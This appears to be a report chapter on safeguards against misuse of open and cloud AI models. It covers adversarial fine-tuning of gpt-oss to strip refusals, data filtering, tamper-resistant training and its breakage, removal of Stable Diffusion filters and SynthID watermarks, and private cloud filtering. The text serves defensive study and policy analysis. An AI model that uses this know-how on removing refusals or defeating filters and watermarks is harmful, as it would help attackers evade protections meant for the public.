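In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose names give their approximate size in billions of weights. OpenAI designed the smaller one to run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both come with a usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify and sell them.

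Before releasing a model, developers commonly test how often it refuses harmful requests, but these tests are a poor guide to what people could do with the weights after retraining them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They assumed an adversary who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

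OpenAI tracks three areas of severe risk, and the researchers tested two of them, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was not close to a dangerous level. They first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

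| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
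| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Checking only the released version of a model can mislead. In the test on biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking because the original had never refused the hacking tests, which left no refusals to remove. The model failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level contest problem to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but the same number on a live system would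 probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either area. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. It released gpt-oss and kept the retrained versions private.

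This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, although OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that a real adversary might do better. They also didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had left out of the original training. But they didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so gpt-oss's lead over those models may be smaller than it looks. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

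When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered the models hardly "open" because the company kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced systems. OpenAI didn't publish the training data for gpt-oss either, so outsiders can't check which biology documents it removed.

Judging a release against models that are already available can let the total risk keep rising, because each new model may look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and suggest that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

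OpenAI has since kept its most capable models on its own servers. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that Astra needed stronger safeguards, which would be hard to enforce on a copy that users ran themselves. OpenAI's listed releases from late September to early November 2026 include GPT-6.1 Sol and other closed models, but no open-weight models.

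### Keeping dangerous material out of training

A model without refusals can still provide only information it has learned or can infer, so developers can try to prevent it from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

They used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible harmful uses. A simple program then accepted any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the documents. The strictest filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a trained classifier examined the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

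To test the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues asked them about fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. They had to remove many questions from an existing multiple-choice test because models could guess the answers without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four choices would score 25%. On a harder version, in which the models didn't see the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

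The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of text. The best safeguards added after the main training withstood less than a tenth as much.

Filtered models could still answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics helped prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood a combination of further training and supplied documents. A filtered model might still be less useful to an attacker than one that knows the subject, because human experts search for information better than novices do. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers haven't directly tested whether large models also search better when they know the subject.

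Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Abusive language is widespread, and writing a threatening letter takes no specialist knowledge, so filtering does almost nothing to stop the man in the earlier example.

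Ten thousand training steps would also cost an attacker little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable training material. O'Brien and colleagues expected that material to be the main obstacle, and noted that the relatively harmless documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The protection may therefore last only until somebody assembles the necessary material and shares it.

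Filtering appears to have more effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that one unwanted sentence wouldn't remove an entire biology article from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite their limited medical knowledge.

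Maiwald and colleagues found a similar effect of size in models that process protein sequences rather than ordinary language. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on those proteins more in larger models. Restoring the lost ability also cost more as models grew, but even for the largest, with 3 billion parameters, it cost at most about $80 in computing. Developers often publish the weights of specialised biology models like these, and filtering the training data has been their main safeguard.

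Mild filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists shared training-data filters as a research priority, both for abusive images of children and for weapons.

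### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model's refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate the attack in advance. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one such method, called PATCHER. The developer first runs a simulated attack on a copy of the model for many training steps and records how much each weight has changed.

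If θ stands for the original weights and δ for the recorded changes, then θ + δ is the model after the attack. The developer now adjusts θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

The loss is low when the model gives safe answers. The first term therefore rewards the model for staying safe after the attack, the second for being safe beforehand, and α sets the balance between them. The developer then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the process. Some earlier methods calculated a new attack for every adjustment of the weights, so long attacks took too much computation to simulate. PATCHER reuses each attack for several adjustments.

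In one test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attack got harmful answers 56.0% of the time with ordinary safety training and 18.2% of the time with the PATCHER defence. Three earlier defences did worse than ordinary safety training. But when the attacker used different training data, the attack succeeded 71.4% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 76.1% against ordinary safety training. This is a serious weakness, because a developer can't choose which data an attacker will use.

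Defences against tampering have performed poorly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine types of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing help. To exclude attacks that simply ruined the model, they counted only cases in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The most effective attack on each model still produced a harm score above 0.74.

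One of the defended models was trained with TAR, an earlier method that also simulates attacks. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended version's, but its score on the general test had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much ability.

Some defences may still stop a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues weakened an attack and tuned a defence called Booster against it, the harm score for one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster made little difference against the full-strength attack. Most of the models they tested had no more than 8 billion parameters, but two larger ones were just as vulnerable in early tests. Hossain and colleagues didn't test PATCHER, which appeared later, or models with filtered training data.

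Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that researchers who propose defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other people attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. PATCHER's results should therefore be treated as provisional until outsiders have tried to break it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

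The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open-weight models tended to trail by six to twelve months, and in 2026 Hossain and colleagues put the gap at only several months. Both cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI instead of measuring the gap themselves. That report found that open models had lagged by 5 to 22 months on benchmarks.

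If a gap of six to twelve months also held for hacking, then between about March and September 2027 an open-weight model could match the abilities that OpenAI rated "Critical" in Astra. This projection is rough, because a gap on benchmarks may not match the gap in real attacks, and a developer could withhold the weights.

These estimates describe the best open-weight models, many of which are too large for an ordinary laptop. A home user can rent a bigger computer or use a smaller model that is further behind. This gap in capability matters a great deal for finding unknown flaws in a bank's software but hardly at all for writing an abusive message.

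### The dispute over releasing weights

People who favour open weights argue that withholding them could make the world less safe. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly and check its developer's claims. Hospitals and other organisations can use one without sending private records to another company. Tse and colleagues add that people defending computer systems can adapt such a model and run it on their own machines, so they depend less on a few providers.

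Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions push people towards services that are harder to supervise. Countries without advanced data centres would also become more dependent on foreign providers. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI commonly uses. Closed models can also be tampered with, because some companies let customers retrain them through an online service.

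The evidence for displacement is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people evade bans at work, but not what they would do if developers stopped publishing weights. His other main example, the smuggling of restricted AI chips, concerns hardware. A company can retrain a closed model through an online service, but the provider can inspect the training data and close the account. The provider can't do either once the weights are on someone else's computer.

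Gomes proposes hardware controls, such as attestation built into chips and limits on unverified computing, as an alternative to restricting access. These might work in large data centres but would do much less about models that already run on ordinary laptops, which have no such controls and may stay offline. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are unresolved problems.

The main argument for caution is that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are published. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can warn people and publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also want developers to assess the most harmful version a well-resourced attacker could make,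 not just the version planned for release.

Much of the disagreement is about how much one developer can achieve by withholding a model. If a similar model is already available, withholding a new one protects very few people and denies everyone else its benefits. The case for withholding is much stronger if the model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, because even a few months' delay would give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses.

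Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though Z.AI helped write their recommendations. While the model was still on Z.AI's servers, the company could have corrected a problem for every user or cancelled the release.

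## Apple's image generator and its move from the phone to the cloud

The first version of Apple's image generator, Image Playground, made pictures on customers' own devices. In 2026 Apple moved the work to its servers, the opposite direction from GLM-5.3. At the same time, it dropped a restriction that had stopped the pictures from looking real.

### Three cartoon-like styles

Apple announced Image Playground in June 2024. A user typed a description or picked a photo of a friend, and the device generated a picture and showed a preview without using a server, according to MacRumors' *Apple Unveils 'Image Playground' On-Device AI Image Generator* (2024). The app offered only three styles: animation, illustration and sketch.

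Apple's executives explained this limit at the time. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, said "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes", or convincing fake pictures of real people. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks* reported that he saw no reason to offer realism in a first version when many other tools already did. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave The Wall Street Journal a similar explanation in October 2024. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the pictures weren't photorealistic, but "Not because the underlying model couldn't" make them so. He said Apple didn't want anyone to wonder whether the interviewer, Joanna Stern, had really worn a fuzzy hat.

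Limiting style is an unusual safeguard because it doesn't depend on judging each request. A deepfake filter has to detect that a picture shows a real person and assess whether it could mislead anyone, and it will sometimes be wrong. If every picture looks like a cartoon, hardly anyone will mistake one for a photograph, whoever is in it. The limit also works offline, without Apple seeing any requests. Willison drew attention to it in 2024 and asked whether it was an ethical approach to AI images.

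Apple also restricted the content of pictures, because a cartoon can still humiliate someone. MacSparky's *Apple's Image Playground*, an account of the test version of iOS 18.2, describes strict limits on pictures of real people and a refusal to draw a Mac mini. One App Store reviewer asked for a fight between an eel and a tiger, and complained that the app didn't recognise the words. The style limit had a serious drawback too, since it denied everyone realistic pictures, even of harmless subjects such as trees.

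If Federighi was right about the model, the limit came from something Apple had added to it, perhaps extra training or a restriction in the software. Someone who managed to run the weights outside Apple's software might then have been able to remove the limit. As with Apple's language model, downloading a different image model was easier.

Apple loosened its limit on realistic images before moving its model to the cloud. In iOS 26 it connected Image Playground to ChatGPT, whose "Any Style" option could produce realistic images. AppleInsider (2026) found that Apple's support page included a suggestion to ask for a realistic stork for a baby shower invitation.

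### Realistic pictures in iOS 27

Apple announced in June 2026 that its own model would make photorealistic images too (Apple, 2026). The model, ADM 3 Cloud, runs on Apple's Private Cloud Compute and also makes custom emoji called Genmoji. Adapters fit it to particular editing jobs, such as moving an object the user has circled.

The same announcement introduced new tools for editing real photographs. Spatial Reframing shifts the angle of a photo as if the photographer had stood somewhere else, and generates new content only where the perspective has changed. Extend adds scenery around the edges, up to 25% on each side and only once. Like the old cartoon styles, these limits apply to everyone and don't depend on software to infer the user's intent. Jon McCormack, who runs software engineering for Apple's camera and photo apps, said the company wanted to help people refine a memory, according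 to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27’s new AI features in Photos*.

Image Playground now has "far fewer restrictions than before", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 lets you create your own iPhone wallpapers*. The three original styles are now presets that a user can ignore. A developer can still restrict which presets appear in an app, or remove the tool for choosing people from the user's photo library. For example, a greeting-card app for children might do both.

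Apple also said in June that image generation would have daily limits, and that most subscribers to its iCloud+ storage plans would get more use. A later Apple support article says the limits will come "in the future" and that people who reach one will have to wait before using the feature again. It gives no numbers. Apple says the limits are meant to keep the service reliable. They could also slow down somebody who wants hundreds of fake pictures, though a single picture may be enough to harass a person.

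### Whether the phone still makes simple pictures

Reports have disagreed about whether the new Image Playground runs entirely in the cloud. Cult of Mac's *Shocker! Image Playground in iOS 27 is actually useful* (2026), a preview of the first test version, reported that most images were generated on the device and only high-quality photorealistic ones on Apple's servers.

Apple's descriptions contradict this. In *Create high-quality images using Image Playground* (2026), a talk for developers, an engineer describes the animation, illustration, sketch and Genmoji styles, then says, "All of this runs on Private Cloud Compute". The App Store description of the released app also places the models there and doesn't mention local generation. Cult of Mac didn't report trying the app with the network off, which would have been a simple test.

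Apple has also stopped other apps from using the local model. Since iOS 18.4, a tool called ImageCreator had let apps generate pictures in the background without showing Apple's screen. Apple's notice, reposted in API Evangelist's *Deprecation of the ImageCreator class* (2026), says that ImageCreator used "the on-device image generation model" and would stop working in iOS 27. Apple's documentation page *init()* confirms that ImageCreator now returns an error.

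The released iOS 27 therefore almost certainly generates even simple sketches on Apple's servers. Developers who want to generate images on the phone have to supply their own model. Owners who stay on iOS 26 can presumably keep the local model, with its cartoon styles.

### How an invisible watermark works

In 2024 Apple labelled its generated pictures in their metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the image. MacRumors' *Apple Shares First Example of Image Playground in Action* (2024) described such a label on a cartoon of Federighi's dog. Metadata is easy to read, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites remove it from uploaded files.

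Apple now also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It changes the picture's pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a detector can recognise.

A simple textbook version shows how such a faint pattern can be detected. A secret key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each of *N* pixels. The software brightens every +1 pixel by a small amount ε and darkens every −1 pixel by the same amount. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by its +1 or −1, and averages the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving an average of around σ/√*N*, where σ is the typical variation in brightness. In a marked picture, the average is close to ε.

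With a million pixels and a σ of 50 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the leftover in an unmarked picture is about 50/1,000, or 0.05. Changing each pixel by one brightness level produces a signal 20 times as large. If someone crops away half the picture, the signal is still about 14 times the leftover, provided the detector can line up the remaining half with the key.

SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern like this. One network adds the mark and another detects it. Engineers can train such a pair on cropped, compressed or recoloured pictures, so that the detector learns to find the mark after ordinary changes. A stronger mark survives more editing but is more likely to show.

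Many image generators add no mark, so a picture without one may still be fake. Apple also marks photographs edited with its AI tools, so a genuine holiday photo with a stranger removed carries the SynthID mark, as does an entirely invented scene. A detector that reports only whether a mark is present would give the same result for both. A mark helps the person who receives a picture only if that person, or an app, checks for it.

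### How well the marks survive

Google designed SynthID to survive common edits such as filters, colour changes and the compression that happens when people save or send a picture. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

Invisible watermarks are much harder to protect against deliberate removal. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks it was given, with very little loss of picture quality. Those weren't SynthID watermarks, but in 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their tool, UnMarker, removed SynthID from most of the images they tested. Google disputed the success rate they reported.

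These results don't give a removal rate for pictures from Image Playground, whose version of the mark may differ, and Apple hasn't published one. They are still good reason to treat SynthID as a way to label pictures from honest or careless users. Most people who share a picture have no interest in removing its mark, and ordinary compression probably won't remove it, but someone deliberately making a deepfake may make the effort to do so.

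If a server adds the mark, the phone receives a picture that already contains it. Even an owner with root access has no unmarked copy and can only try to damage the mark afterwards. If software on the phone adds the mark, the model first produces an unmarked picture there. An owner who controls the system could in principle save that picture before the software marks it, and would then have no mark to remove.

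Apple hasn't said exactly where it adds the SynthID watermark. Image Playground's pictures come from Apple's servers, so it would make sense to add the watermark there before sending them.

### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

Stable Diffusion is the best-known image generator whose protections depended on the user. Stability AI and its research partners released the model's weights in August 2022. The model could make realistic pictures on a home computer with a good graphics card.

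The developers' sample program came with two protections, an invisible watermark and a safety filter. The filter converted each finished picture into a list of numbers representing its content, compared this list with stored lists for forbidden concepts, and withheld the picture if any of them was too similar. Both protections were separate from the model, so people who ran it themselves could leave them out, and many did.

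The filter's developers published its stored lists of numbers without naming the concepts they stood for, but as with Apple's rule files, the contents didn't stay secret for long. In 2022, Javier Rando and other researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, worked out the names and found that the filter checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore.

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 and moved part of the protection into the model. It used a classifier to remove sexual pictures from the training data, so that the model would be poor at making them even with no filter running. The classifier also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew people badly. Version 2.1, released in December, used a less strict threshold.

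Undoing this change was harder than switching off a program, but people could still retrain the model or keep using the first version. Apple's first image model was harder to alter because Apple never offered the model's weights for download.

### Why Apple moved the model

Apple might have moved image generation to the cloud to make it safer, or because it wanted a larger and better model than a phone can run comfortably. In 2024, Apple executives Giannandrea and Federighi explained why the generator's pictures looked like cartoons. The model ran on the device at the time, and Apple presented that as an advantage. Their statements are sometimes taken as evidence that Apple moved the model for safety, but they were about the style of the pictures, not where the model ran.

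When Apple announced the move in 2026, it talked about what the new model could do. Leslie Ikemoto, an Apple director quoted in PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026), credited the realistic pictures to "our new generative model that runs on Private Cloud Compute". In Apple's developer talk, an engineer linked the usage limits to "powerful server models" and the end of ImageCreator to the models' move to the cloud. Apple says it trains and tests all its models for safety, but it hasn't connected this to its decision to run the image model on a server.

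The product changes also fit the safety explanation poorly. Apple began offering the realism it had earlier held back and relaxed other restrictions. A company worried mainly about deepfakes could have moved the model to the cloud and kept the cartoon styles. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, a developer worried that anyone who found a photo of them online could now make a realistic picture of them doing anything.

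Results from the old model support the quality explanation. Cult of Mac gave the old and new versions the same prompts. The old one drew a dragon with five limbs and got the laces of an American football wrong, while the new one drew both well. Mistakes like these would have been more obvious in a picture meant to look like a photograph, even if Federighi was right that the 2024 model could produce something photorealistic.

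The model's size is a less certain reason for the move. iDrop News' *Image Playground Grows Up with Photorealistic AI in iOS 27* calls running the new model on the device "too big of an ask", but this is a journalist's opinion. Apple hasn't said how many parameters ADM 3 Cloud has, and describes it as parameter-efficient. Stable Diffusion could already make realistic pictures without a data centre in 2022. But Image Playground has to work on phones as old as the iPhone 15 Pro, which can't run Apple's best on-device language model. On a server, Apple can use one large model for all these phones.

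The cost of running that server helps explain why Apple dropped ImageCreator. In the forum thread *Why is ImageCreator deprecated in iOS 27?*, a game developer described generating 81 pictures in the background for each level. This cost Apple nothing while the player's phone did the work. Crosley, in *ImageCreator Is Deprecated*, argues that a tool apps can call repeatedly fits badly with a metered server, whereas Apple's own screen requires a person to ask for each picture. An Apple engineer in the thread said he didn't know the reason.

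The move may have made some misuse harder, even if Apple didn't intend it to. A man who wants a fake photograph of his former partner can no longer try to alter the image model or its filter on his own phone, and any picture he gets should carry a mark. But in 2024 the app would have given him only a cartoon, whereas now, if Apple's filter fails to block his request, he gets a picture that other people may believe.

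## Filters inside Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple's new image model runs on Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. Both companies designed their systems so that even their own staff can't see what users send, so they have to run their filters without the logs and account histories that usually supplement them.

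### How a phone sends a request to Google

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed Google's system for the security firm NCC Group, and they trace a request through it in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The phone first proves to a token server that it is genuine. The server sends it a fresh random number, and the phone returns this in a new certificate, signed with a key that the manufacturer put in protected hardware. If the certificates are valid and the phone hasn't requested tokens too often, the server signs an anonymous token, which works like a ticket with no name on it.

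The server signs the token without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature. In the textbook version, the server publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *N*. The server has chosen *d* so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. The phone picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends

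*x* = *m* × *r*ᵉ

The server returns *x*ᵈ, which equals *m*ᵈ × *r*. The phone divides this by *r* and keeps *m*ᵈ, the server's signature on *m*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m*. The server received only *x*, which could have come from any token because *r* was random. When the phone later presents *m*, Google can tell that it signed the token but not for which phone.

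The phone shows its token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which forwards the traffic so that Google doesn't see the phone's network address. The phone then opens an encrypted session with a Google server, which the relay can't read. Google's key store decrypts the session only for a server that has passed attestation. That server and the others that handle the request run in trusted execution environments and check one another before exchanging data. One of them chooses a machine to run the model on Google's own AI chips.

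| Part of the system | What it learns | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Token server | Which device is asking, and how often | The prompt and the finished token |
| Relay | The phone's network address | The prompt and the reply |
| Protected servers | The prompt and the reply | The phone's address and identity |

The model's reply goes through one more set of protected servers, the AI Safety Modules, before it returns to the phone. These check that the reply complies with Google's policies and doesn't include copyrighted content. Anderson and colleagues don't describe a separate filter for prompts. Google's launch post, *Private AI Compute*, presents the privacy protections as an addition to the company's "existing AI safeguards", which presumably include the model's trained refusals.

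The model and the filter both run on protected servers, so someone with root access to the phone can change the app or reword the prompt but can't get the reply before the filter has checked it.

### What NCC Group examined

Google hired NCC Group in spring 2025 to review its private cloud. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days: 21 on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public report. They considered the AI Safety Modules only in the architecture stage, and didn't measure how often the modules miss a forbidden reply or block a harmless one. Google doesn't give these rates in its technical brief either. The review is therefore good evidence about privacy but provides almost no evidence about how well the filter works.

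The consultants also left out the phone apps and the AMD technology that isolates many of the servers. The AMD exclusion matters because in 2025 researchers with physical access broke that technology, and similar ones from Intel and NVIDIA, with less than $1,000 of equipment. For some checks the consultants had to rely on Google. For example, they watched by screen share as Google crashed its own programs to show that the crashes didn't save a copy of the programs' memory.

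NCC Group reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws could let an attacker exhaust the system's memory. The third was that timing could reveal who had sent a request. If only one phone had contacted the token server just before a prompt arrived, Google could guess that the prompt came from that phone. Google replied that such matches are difficult because so many people use the system at once.

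Two lesser findings concern abuse controls. A malicious app could use up a phone's allowance of certificates, causing Google to mistake the owner for an abuser and refuse service. Anyone who extracted the keys from a phone's protected hardware could make unlimited requests.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that users have strong protection against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole. Google designs the AI chips and controls the system that verifies the servers, so it could copy users' data. They consider this unavoidable for now, because computing on data without decrypting it is far too slow for AI models.

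### How Apple's private cloud works

Apple also uses blind signatures and an outside relay, but with two kinds of token. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) describes how a device first gets a long-lived token, which shows that it may use the service, and then uses it to get a batch of single-use tokens through the relay. Each request carries a single-use token outside the encrypted content, for a gateway to check, and the long-lived token inside it, where only the server that runs the model can read it.

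Before sending a request, the device gets a list of available servers and checks what software each one is running. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, its original account of the design, the server deletes the user's data once it has replied. It also changes the encryption keys for its storage at every restart, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable. Apple's staff can't log in remotely, even during an emergency, and log entries can leave the server only if they are of a kind Apple has approved in advance.

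Apple records every version of the server software in a public log that it can't secretly alter, and devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log. Apple also promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on a Mac and rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

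Outsiders still can't check everything. Apple has published only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues couldn't rebuild the finished programs from it to confirm that the two matched. They also found that Apple checked tokens less strictly than it had documented. For example, a single-use token worked two to five times. They reported these problems to Apple, which clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks. None of these problems let them read another person's prompt, and their tests supported Apple's claim that replies don't depend on a user's earlier requests.

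In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. The machines there use NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Google's employees now have physical custody of machines that handle Apple customers' requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards against misuse of that access. Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and a permanent ledger lists all the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak data, attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so subverting one isn't enough. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so early testers used the system before all of them were in place.

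### Where Apple's guardrails run

Apple doesn't say where its guardrails check requests sent to the cloud. Its 2024 design account covers encryption, deletion and public inspection but doesn't describe a content filter, and its account of the 2026 extension doesn't mention guardrails. Apple's developer guide, *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*, explains how to switch an app from the on-device model to the cloud one by changing one line of code, but not whether the guardrails move too. Dittmar and colleagues write that Apple's AI has filters similar to those of other models, but they don't say where those filters run, and they tested the model's knowledge and biases, not its filters.

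The guardrails could run on the device, checking the prompt before encryption and the reply after decryption, but someone who controlled the operating system might be able to remove them. They could instead run beside the cloud model, as Google's do, where no user could change them.

When Apple offered its cloud model only for set tasks such as summarising an email, Dittmar and colleagues could ask it whatever they liked from Macs whose security protections they had turned off. Controlling the device therefore let them bypass the interface's limit on requests. It might also have let them remove any filter that ran on the device, but not one that ran on the server.

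Outsiders may be able to settle the question, since Apple publishes the server software for inspection. But people who can inspect a filter can also study it for weaknesses. Apple's research tools come with demonstration models, so the company may limit this risk by keeping some of its models private.

### The phone checks the server

When a phone requests a download of Gemini Nano, Google checks the phone's state. In a private cloud, the user's device also checks the provider's server through attestation. The device can protect the user's data by refusing to use a server that runs the wrong software, but it can't make the server run a more lenient filter.

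Apple's devices check the server against the public log themselves. Google's phones rely more on Google, trusting a key that its internal systems release only to approved servers. At the time of NCC Group's review, only Google and auditors Google had admitted could independently verify the servers. Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes a public ledger of digital fingerprints for its server software and a plan to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

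In a private cloud, the provider can replace a filter for everyone at once, whereas Apple's fix for its on-device guardrails reached each phone only when the owner installed it. Apple has to record a fingerprint of new server software in a public log before devices will use it, so outsiders can see that something has changed. But they can't tell from the fingerprint whether the filter has improved, and Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software itself.

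### Terms for outside developers

Since iOS 27, some outside developers can use Apple's cloud language model in their own apps. Under Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, they have to belong to the App Store Small Business Program and have no app with 2 million or more first-time downloads. They also need an entitlement, a permission that Apple assigns to their account. Apple doesn't charge them for the model. A developer whose app reaches the download limit, or who leaves the programme, has six months to move to an alternative. A successful app may therefore have to switch to another company's model and filters.

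Apple's cloud model accepts about 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for the on-device model, and can reason through a problem before answering. Each user has a daily request limit, which is higher on larger paid iCloud+ plans. Apple advises developers to fall back on the on-device model when there is no connection, so the same prompt may be subject to different protections depending on whether the device is online.

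Apple can withhold the entitlement from a developer it doesn't trust, but Daring Fireball's *TwoMillionKit* (2026) reported in July that Mac apps from outside the App Store could use the cloud model without the entitlement.

Apple's promise not to keep prompts doesn't apply to the app's developer, who could keep a record of them and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, as developers could with Gemini Nano.

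### What the providers can no longer see

Suppose the man who wants to threaten his former partner uses an app that relies on a private cloud. The filter blocks his first attempt, and he rewords it. An ordinary cloud service could add both attempts to his account's history. In Google's private cloud, the phone has to set up a new session for each prompt. Anderson and colleagues report that the design prevents Google from telling whether two requests came from the same person, so Google would not know that he had tried before.

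Google can't have a person review a user's prompts, so the filter alone has to distinguish a real threat from dialogue in a crime novel. Staff have to improve the filter using their own tests and user complaints, as with Apple's on-device guardrails.

Google can't ban a user for writing a threat, because the protected servers process the threat without the user's identity and the token server, which can identify the device, never receives the threat. A ban would require some signal to pass between the protected servers and the token server.

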